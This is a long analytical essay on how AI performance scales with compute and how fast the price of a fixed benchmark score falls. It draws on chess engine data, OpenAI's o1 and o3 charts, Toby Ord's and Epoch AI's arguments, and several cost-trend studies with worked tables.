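Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had planned its hardware using a similar rule of 200 points per tenfold increase.

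This comparison mixes a with b, because programs improved while computers became faster. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern engine could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Running one program at different speeds measures a more cleanly. The developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, calculate the gain in rating as 142.987 times the natural logarithm of the speed-up. This gives 99 points per doubling, so the historical figure of 73 does not look inflated.

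*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the Stockfish formula in reverse to convert rating gains into equivalent computing power. If a new version of the program gains 99 points on the same hardware, the improvement is equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. In the equation, b/a represents this rate at which progress substitutes for spending.

However, the gain per doubling is not constant. In the forum thread *Elo versus speed*, Larry Kaufman wrote of the engine Komodo that the gain "drops off rather sharply with each additional doubling". By Kaufman's rule of thumb, a 1% increase in speed is worth about two points in extremely fast games but only about one in slower games. A doubling is about 70 such steps, which would add roughly 140 points in the fast games and 70 in the slow ones. Kaufman also observed that the familiar figure of 50 to 70 points now applied at much greater search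 depths than it had 20 years earlier. The long straight line in chess may therefore consist of many curves that each flatten, with new programs taking over as the gains from older ones shrink.

Chess ratings kept rising even after spending on hardware fell. According to Thompson and colleagues, the hardware cost of chess systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then declined, so g in the equation became negative. Better programs and cheaper chips more than made up for the smaller budgets.

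Other fields show a similar pattern. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in the board game Go, a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts, and a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale in protein folding. The protein-folding estimate rests on only five systems. In Go, computing power explained only 49% of the variation in performance, so better methods may have contributed more there.

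### OpenAI's o1 charts

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing power used to answer the questions. On both charts, the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the points lie close to a straight line. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* concluded that accuracy rises linearly as computing power rises exponentially, which is the same pattern as in the chess data.

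OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis covers a 100-fold increase. By his reading, 100 times more inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so reinforcement learning would need four factors of ten instead of two, or a 10,000-fold increase, to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

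The 10,000-fold figure is sensitive to small errors. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point gain would take about a 4,300-fold increase. Rounding the slope down to 15 points raises that to 10,000-fold. Ord found support for the figure in a later chart for OpenAI's o3 model, on another version of AIME, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also noted that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. That fits the same ratio, because a threefold increase is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

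How the buyer spends the money also affects the slope. OpenAI reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME with one answer per problem and 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers. Measured in logits, which adjust for the smaller room for improvement near 100%, the score rose by 0.3 per tenfold increase in computing, compared with 1.4 for the line from 20% to 80% in Ord's reading. o1 apparently benefited much more from computing power used for a longer chain of working than for a vote among separate answers. It scored 93% when OpenAI instead used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers.

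### What a logarithmic cost axis hides

Ord made a more general objection to such charts in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025). A logarithmic horizontal axis makes exponentially growing costs look modest, just as a logarithmic vertical axis does with exponential progress. If the score rises in a straight line along a logarithmic cost axis, each further point costs more than the last.

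Ord argues that exponentially rising cost is typical of brute force, or trying the same basic approach over and over. In an experiment Ord cites, researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved also formed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%.

Simple probability can produce this pattern. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A problem with p = 10% takes about 10 attempts, one with p = 1% about 100, and one with p = 0.1% about 1,000. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems at each of these levels, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems. A straight line therefore does not show whether a model is reasoning more cleverly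 or using brute force, though Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force.

The o3 results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, showed how large the hidden cost was. The best o1 result was 32%, and o3 reached 88%. But o3's most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much computing power as o1's cheapest, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. The published chart had no results for the two models at the same cost, so readers could not tell how much of the gain came from a better model. Assuming that the cost of a given performance falls about fourfold a year, Ord estimated that the 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. At the average of 13-fold a year that Roodman and Bye later measured, it would take 2.7 years.

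To separate a better model from a bigger budget, one has to compare whole curves. Ord distinguishes three kinds of improvement:

- A shift to the left makes every score cheaper by the same factor. In the equation, this is an increase in b·t.
- A steeper slope, or larger a, saves more at higher scores. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, a method by which game programs skip moves that cannot affect their choice. At best, it reduces a search of a million positions to about a thousand, and one of a trillion to about a million.
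- A higher plateau puts scores within reach that no budget could buy before.

Costs can also rise exponentially because the tasks are getting bigger. If five points on an index correspond to a doubling of task length, and the AI's cost is proportional to task length, the cost doubles every five points, but so does the cost of paying a human to do the same tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* reserves "inference scaling" for gains that raise the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. Whether that fraction is rising is a separate empirical question, which Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines for METR's tasks.

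For training, the axis can exaggerate the rise in cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training chart for o1 shows only the computing power used for reinforcement learning and omits pre-training, the earlier and much larger stage in which a model learns from text. If pre-training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 1, raising reinforcement learning to 10 adds only 9% to the total. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5, yet both steps have the same length on the chart. This is why Ord considered the early gains from reinforcement learning good value. In October 2025, Ord thought that the leading companies were close to the point where the two stages cost the same, and that such inexpensive gains were nearly over.

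Overall progress did not slow down in the following year. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Ord's estimate of the slope could still be right, since more spending or better methods could have produced the acceleration. But the acceleration shows that the high cost of gains in one type of training is a weak basis for predicting a general slowdown.

### Denain's reply and the slope of reinforcement learning

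In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that, for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, extra inference is often a more efficient use of computing power than extra reinforcement learning. They disagreed about how far to trust the 10,000-fold figure. The o1 charts have only a few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and outsiders don't know the details of the training.

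Denain's more important objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training bill, so the early charts may show an immature method. Denain cited *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which a new training recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of an established one, GRPO. As Denain acknowledged, these experiments used much less computing power than OpenAI's models, so they show that the slope can change but not what it was for o3.

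Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing recipes. They describe the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computing power that produces half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Around C_mid, the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, with a slope of about 0.58·B·(A − R₀) per tenfold increase in C. A recipe's curve can therefore be steeper in the middle because B is larger, the ceiling is higher, or both.

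In the experiments, changing the order of the training data mainly affected how efficiently the model approached the ceiling, while using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better with little computing power ended up worse with a lot, so choosing a recipe by its slope early in training can lead to the wrong choice.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 hours of a ScaleRL run with a single stable recipe, and its prediction closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the S-curve and the straight line as local approximations to the same training process. In that paper's tests, how reliable such forecasts were depended on the training data and the subject of the test. Ord's straight line is thus a reasonable summary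 of the middle of one curve, but extending it over several more factors of ten requires the recipe and the ceiling to stay the same.

### Where the simple model breaks

The equation uses one value of a for every task, but real slopes differ widely between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave frontier models much larger token budgets than usual and recorded their scores as token use increased. The table shows average results for six models, and the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

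| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
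| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The conversions for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are rough because their budgets less than doubled. The FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way. Even so, a tenfold increase in budget clearly helped far more in mathematics than on the medical benchmark. All the models used the same simple setup, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different setup might get more out of the extra tokens.

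The slope also changes over time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most later models. Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. In the equation, progress adds the same b points at every budget, but part of the progress in these tests appeared only at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget would therefore have underestimated it.

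Training can even raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while lowering it over many attempts. When Cheng and colleagues trained small open models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the models usually became better at solving a problem on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, because the training had concentrated their answers on fewer strategies. A single value of b cannot describe this change, since the trained model is better for a buyer with a small budget but worse for a buyer with a large one. On a planning task that one model rarely solved before training, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

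b also depends on spending. Part of it comes from ever larger training runs, whose cost is not included in C. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that gains from exponentially growing inputs are temporary because the inputs cannot grow forever. If training budgets stopped growing, b would probably fall too. Frontier spending also helps improve cheap models, since developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, as Denain notes. If frontier spending stopped rising, the price of older capabilities might therefore fall more slowly than in the worked example, where the rate of decline stayed constant.

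Ceilings are another problem, and they come in two kinds. One belongs to the test, because no model can score more than 100%. Logits remove this one. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1 in the S-curve above, then

ln(R/(1 − R)) = B·ln(C/C_mid)

The logit of the score then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, as the simple model assumes. The other kind of ceiling is a limit of the model itself. If A is 0.61, the score can never pass 61%, and the curve flattens on the logit scale as well. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy first rises with the logarithm of computing power and then levels off. This happens at moderate computing budgets on easy mathematics tests and at much larger ones on AIME and GPQA.

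*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) connects the slope to the model's starting skill. Extra computing power helps most when the model can find a correct solution but does not yet do so reliably. A model that is too weak for the task mostly repeats its failures, and one that already solves nearly everything has little left to gain.

A weak model may be unable to do a task at any price. In the repeated-attempts formula, a problem with p = 0 stays unsolved for any N. The worked example leaves out this limit. It implies that a buyer in year 0 could have had the frontier score of year 3 by paying about $31,600 per task, but for many tasks no amount of spending would have been enough. Denain points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference.

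When models in McFadyen and colleagues' tests got no feedback on their answers, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended before the tokens ran out because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Spending more would not have helped those runs unless it had also paid for a different approach. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs used the whole budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

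## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

In the simple model of the previous section, the price of any score falls by the same factor every year. Several research groups have estimated this factor from published prices and test results. Their estimates range from 1.2-fold to 900-fold a year, and differ mostly because the groups chose different models, scores and dates. Recent studies that count the whole cost of a task and follow the cheapest models find average falls of about 5- to 13-fold a year.

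### From a price list to a yearly rate

An analyst chooses a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the prices. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) includes enough data to follow the calculation by hand. The table shows the prices for a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the level of the original GPT-4. Each price is an average per million tokens, with input prices weighted three times as heavily as output prices.

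| Date | Cheapest model so far | Its score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 26, 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 10, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 13, 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

A model joins the list if it scores at least 33% and costs less than every earlier model that does. The fitted line has the form

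ln P = c − r·t

where P is the price, t is the time in years and c is a constant. Each year divides the price by e^r. For these six models r comes to about 3.75, so the price falls roughly 40-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI reports, and halves about every ten weeks.

The line smooths over some abrupt drops. The price fell 46-fold between late February and early May 2024, then hardly moved for seven months. Using only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 27-fold a year. The same calculation ending in May 2024 gives about 130-fold a year.

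Epoch AI repeated the procedure on six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. Its thresholds were the scores at which a new model set a record, and it required at least four models for a trend. Prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

The fastest rate, 900-fold per year, is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and rests on four models released within seven months. The published price fell about 63-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, so the 900-fold figure is an extrapolation of the fitted line to a full year rather than an observed drop. The slowest rate, 9-fold per year, is for HumanEval, a coding test, and is based on 18 months of prices.

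### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

In a later Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured cost per question instead of price per token, to account fully for the long working of reasoning models. Across five benchmarks from mathematics, science and games of skill, prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They fell 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) for game-based puzzles such as chess problems and 50–52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) for mathematics.

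Prices fell unevenly even within mathematics. The cost of a given score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026). A trend line fitted in the spring of 2026 would have shown almost no decline in cost on that test.

Accounts of the study differ on the period it covers. Roodman and Bye say in their summary that the price has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, but they also say they calculated costs over the last three. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, also gives three years. The benchmark data begin in 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. The five-year figure therefore extends a three-year measurement.

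The summary also seems to misname a model in its best-known example, the 725-fold fall in the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. It says the 30-cent model was OpenAI's o3, released on January 31, 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April, so the example almost certainly starts from o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI was already selling as a cheaper option.

The example ends with GPT-5.6 Luna, at 0.04 cents a question. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when it was released on July 9, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI cut the price by 80%, which would make it $0.20 and $1.20. At the launch price, 0.04 cents would have bought at most 67 output tokens, even ignoring the cost of the input tokens. At the reduced price it buys up to 333. Epoch AI's figure therefore probably uses the reduced price,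 in which case a factor of five in the fall came from a single day's price cut. Without that cut, the price would have fallen about 145-fold, or roughly 30-fold a year.

The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate in log points declines evenly in between, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. A task that cost $10 when it first became possible would then cost 27 cents after one year and 3 cents after two. By that point, the average of 13-fold a year would greatly overstate the savings from waiting another year.

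### Comparisons with other technologies

Roodman and Bye describe the price of AI performance as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples compare rates in log points, as the battery figures confirm. TechSpot reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is 0.14 log points a year, and the AI rate of 2.54 is 18 times as large. This means the price of AI performance halves 18 times in the time it takes the price of batteries to halve once.

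The table converts the multiples into yearly rates. The figures for the older technologies are approximate because the published multiples are rounded.

| Technology | AI's rate as a multiple of this one | Fall in price per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 1 | 13-fold | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
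| Lithium batteries | 18 | 1.15-fold | 5 years |
| Electricity | 54 | 1.05-fold | 15 years |

The computing figure is consistent with an older estimate. According to AI Impacts, the economist William Nordhaus found that computing improved by an average of 55% a year after 1940. In log points, that is about a sixth of AI's rate.

AI's lead over these technologies is large, but the comparison overstates it in two ways. The AI data cover three years, whereas the other series are averages over decades, including slow ones. The electricity data also end in 1973 and the computing data in 2001. It would be fairer to compare AI with the fastest three years of each technology, or to wait until AI has a similarly long record.

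The series also measure different things. A computing series like Nordhaus's tracks the cost of basic operations, so it leaves out savings from better software, while AI's price reflects both better software and cheaper chips. For instance, a computing series would omit the software gains that let later chess engines match Deep Blue on far less hardware. If it measured the cost of a finished result, computing's price would appear to fall faster and AI's lead would look smaller.

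### Gundlach and colleagues' regression

Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fitted one equation to each benchmark instead of a separate line to each score. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, using the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of a benchmark run, including reasoning. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

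The equation is

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + ε

Here β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs on the same day, β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a constant score, and ε is the residual. The price at a constant score therefore falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. This is the previous section's equation solved for cost, with performance measured in logits.

Their main results use only Pareto models, which are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows these results beside those for all models. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals, and a factor below 1 means the price rose.

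| Benchmark and models | Pareto models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, open and closed | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
| GPQA Diamond, open only | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 1.2-fold (0.6 to 2.4) |
| AIME mathematics, open and closed | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
| AIME mathematics, open only | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 2.7-fold (1.4 to 5.2) |
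| SWE-bench Verified, open and closed | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

The paper's headline range of 5- to 10-fold a year comes from the first column. The estimate for software engineering is too uncertain to add much, because its interval runs from a rise in price to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with no progress on that test.

The lowest figure in the table, 1.2-fold, covers every open-weight model tested on GPQA Diamond. At a given score, the average open model became hardly any cheaper over a year, though the best offers became 4.6 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed or skills that the benchmark does not test. The Pareto rate is more useful to a buyer who only wants answers to science questions, since that buyer can ignore those models. The rate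 for all models better describes what developers as a whole were producing.

Test scores are noisy, so restricting the sample to Pareto models favors cheap models that scored well by luck over equally good ones that didn't. When Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both ran GPQA Diamond on the same models, their scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. Methods that pick the cheapest model above a given score also tend to include some lucky ones. The price data are biased in a similar way, because Gundlach and colleagues excluded price rises, which usually happened when cheap providers stopped offering an old model.

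They also divided the models into groups by GPQA Diamond score and fitted a trend within each group. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This resembles Roodman's result for new and old levels, and the two may be the same effect, since the highest scores are usually those models reached most recently. A study would need to track the price of several scores for years after models first reached them to show whether difficulty or newness matters more.

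### How much comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues then split the fall in price among hardware improvements, algorithmic progress and competition. They use the trend for open-weight models as their measure of technical change, and divide it by the yearly improvement in hardware to isolate algorithmic progress. They attribute the remaining difference between closed and open models to competition, which forces the owners of closed models to accept lower margins.

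For hardware, they assume that the cost of the same computing performance falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The table shows the method applied to their results for Pareto models, using the combined trend for open and closed models instead of the trend for closed models alone.

| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
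| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithmic progress is about 3-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, and competition accounts for most of the difference in how fast prices fall on the two benchmarks. In log points, better algorithms explain about 70% of the price decline on GPQA Diamond and just under half of it on AIME.

The hardware figure does not seem to be a weak point. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Using 1.49 instead of 1.43 lowers the estimates of algorithmic progress only to about 3.1.

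A bigger concern is that this "algorithmic progress" is a remainder. It includes better training data, distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one), and anything else that makes open models cheaper at a given score, such as thinner margins at hosting companies or training aimed at the test. The intervals are also wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

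The figure of 3-fold a year has less independent support than it first appears to. Gundlach and colleagues cite one outside check, an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on the same hardware from 2023 to 2025. If that gain accumulated over two years, it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year. That is much closer to their rate of 1.7-fold for the weakest models, which they compare with the same experiment elsewhere.

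### Cost-of-pass and WeirdML

Other researchers have measured the price of a correct answer instead of the price of a score. Erol, El, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose one model charges 2 cents an attempt and is right 10% of the time, and another charges 15 cents and is right 90% of the time. The first costs 20 cents per correct answer and the second about 17 cents, so the second is cheaper despite its higher price per attempt. Using cost per correct answer assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer and try again after a wrong one, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and hard for medical advice.

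Gundlach and colleagues quote figures from this work in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold per year on AIME 2024. AIME is the harder test, so these results don't fit the pattern of prices falling faster at higher levels of performance. With only two benchmarks, it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

The cost of a given score fell faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, halving about every two months in the two years to August 2025. The exact estimate depends on the fitting method. Ordinary regression of log cost on date, which minimizes errors in cost, gives a halving time of 2.37 months. Regressing date on log cost gives 1.67 months, and a method that allows for errors in both gives 1.99 months.

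Over a year, these similar-sounding halving times imply price falls of 33-fold, 146-fold and 65-fold. For Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises, the same three methods give falls of 31-fold, about 3,200-fold and about 365-fold.

The gap arises because the data points are scattered around the fitted line. The halving time from the swapped regression equals the ordinary one multiplied by R², the share of the variation that the line explains. R² is about 70% for WeirdML and about 42% for Aider Polyglot. The ordinary regression is the natural choice for estimating what a score will cost on a given date, because release dates are known exactly and the scatter is mainly in the costs. It shows prices falling at similar rates on the two coding benchmarks, 33-fold and 31-fold a year.

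The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that evaluation costs on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fall about 73-fold a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | November 2021 to February 2025 | A token | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
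| Erol and colleagues | Up to early 2025 | A correct answer | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
| WeirdML | July 2023 to August 2025 | A task | 33- to 146-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run | 5- to 12-fold for Pareto models |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A question | 13-fold |

The last two studies have similar results. Roodman's estimate of 13-fold is within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for AIME and slightly above their interval for GPQA Diamond. The larger difference is between these two studies and Epoch AI's earlier median of 50-fold.

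Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations for it. One is that they price whole benchmark runs, which reflects the growing number of tokens that newer models use. Pricing runs rather than tokens can make a large difference. In its reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI notes that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath at first took 43 million tokens and eight months later took 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token had become more expensive. A study of token prices would have recorded an increase.

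Yet token use probably explains little of this gap. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study to avoid the problem, and it checked six of its trends against the full cost of evaluation. The largest difference was between falls of 200-fold and 400-fold a year, and the rates were otherwise similar.

The second explanation is that the studies cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have changed unusually fast in earlier years, as often happens with a new technology. But Epoch AI's median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it excluded data from before January 2024, which suggests the opposite. The fastest falls were therefore recent when Epoch AI did its analysis, and may have been confined to 2024, which would fit a slowdown in the months that only the later study covers.

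The third is the number of models, where Gundlach and colleagues have the better data. Their largest sample has 93 models, while Epoch AI's 2025 analysis uses 36 distinct prices in total. When a trend has only four or five points, one very cheap release can change the rate severalfold.

The age of the performance levels may explain more of the difference than any of these causes. Each of Epoch AI's 2025 trends begins when a model set a record by reaching that score, and many end within a year or two. Roodman later estimated that prices fall fastest in that period, at first by 75-fold a year. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues gives a lower average because it also includes older levels, some of which models had reached long before April 2024. The WeirdML analysis, like Epoch AI's, tracks each score from when a model first reached it, and it also finds a high rate.

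Each of these averages can be right for the performance levels it covers. Buyers can expect the price of a capability that first appeared last month to fall by a factor of several tens within a year. For a capability that has been on the market for two years, it is more reasonable to expect a 2- to 5-fold fall.

### Subsidies, tuned models and launch prices

Nils Lehr objected that investors may be subsidising AI prices, and he expected Roodman and Bye's curve to be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. But a subsidy makes prices fall faster only if it grows as a share of costs. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices will fall by the same percentage each year as if it always charged the full amount.

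Even a growing subsidy has a limited effect on a three-year trend. A price that falls 13-fold a year is about 2,200 times lower after three years. Suppose that companies charged their full costs in 2023 but only half in 2026. The underlying cost would then have fallen 1,100-fold, or 10.3-fold a year. If they charged only a tenth of their costs in 2026, the underlying cost would still have fallen 6-fold a year. Only an enormous subsidy could account for most of the trend, though a subsidy could easily account for a large part of a price cut over a few months.

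Open-weight models help check whether subsidies explain the falling prices, since a company that hosts somebody else's model has little reason to lose money on it for years. On GPQA Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year, almost as fast as the 5.3-fold for all Pareto models. The gap is much wider on AIME, and subsidy could explain part of it as easily as competition could.

The 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna shows how hard it is to separate these causes. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency, which it says GPT-5.6 itself helped to achieve. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI, and that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas this one came after three weeks. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of a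 larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by only 20%. The difference suggests that OpenAI was also responding to the market for small models, where Chinese competition is strongest, although efficiency gains may also differ between models.

Tuning to the benchmark is a more serious objection because it affects what the score means. A developer can train a small, cheap model on questions like those in the test, or accidentally on the test itself. The model can then reach the same score as an older model without being as capable. Epoch AI warned of this in 2025 and noted that developers seemed to have been using knowledge of benchmarks to guide training more often since 2024. The fastest price trends it found also begin after January 2024, so tuning could explain some of the apparent acceleration.

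Zhu measured the effect in price statistics by leaving out the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination. The ranking of the models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the two rankings, but the price index changed by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. A stable ranking therefore does not guarantee a reliable price trend, because the trend also depends on the distances between models.

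Like subsidies, tuning models to benchmarks speeds up the measured trend only if it increases over time. If tuning had no effect in 2023 but by 2026 let models score as well as ones that cost three times as much, a measured price fall of 13-fold a year would correspond to a true fall of 9-fold, which is still very fast. The effect could be larger for a buyer whose work is unlike any benchmark. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article, writing as Mira, argued that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, so its price should fall much more slowly. That is plausible, since the price of human time does not fall 13-fold a year, but the benchmark data cannot show whether it is true.

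Launch prices cause a different problem, because they may include a premium that a company can charge while only its model reaches a given score. Buyers do pay this premium, but its disappearance is little evidence of technical change. An analyst studying technical change might therefore drop the first price of each trend. In the worked example at the start of this section, however, dropping GPT-4's launch price raises the fitted rate of decline from about 40-fold to about 75-fold a year, because the remaining five points give more weight to the sudden fall of spring 2024. This is only one example, but a premium is clearly not the only reason for steep early falls.

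The order in which a company releases its models can also affect how fast the price appears to fall. Companies often release their largest model first and a smaller version weeks or months later. If the smaller model reaches the same score at a lower price, the trend begins with a steep fall, even though the company may have been developing both models at once. If it had released both on the same day, the first recorded price would have been the lower one, and the trend would not show that early fall.

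In a recent example of a steep early fall, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index ten weeks later, at about 15% of the cost per task. That is a 6.7-fold fall, compared with about 2.3-fold over ten weeks at Roodman's rate for newly reached levels, 75-fold a year. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index now consists mainly of demanding work, such as coding, scientific problems and office tasks, so the rapid early fall is not confined to exam questions.

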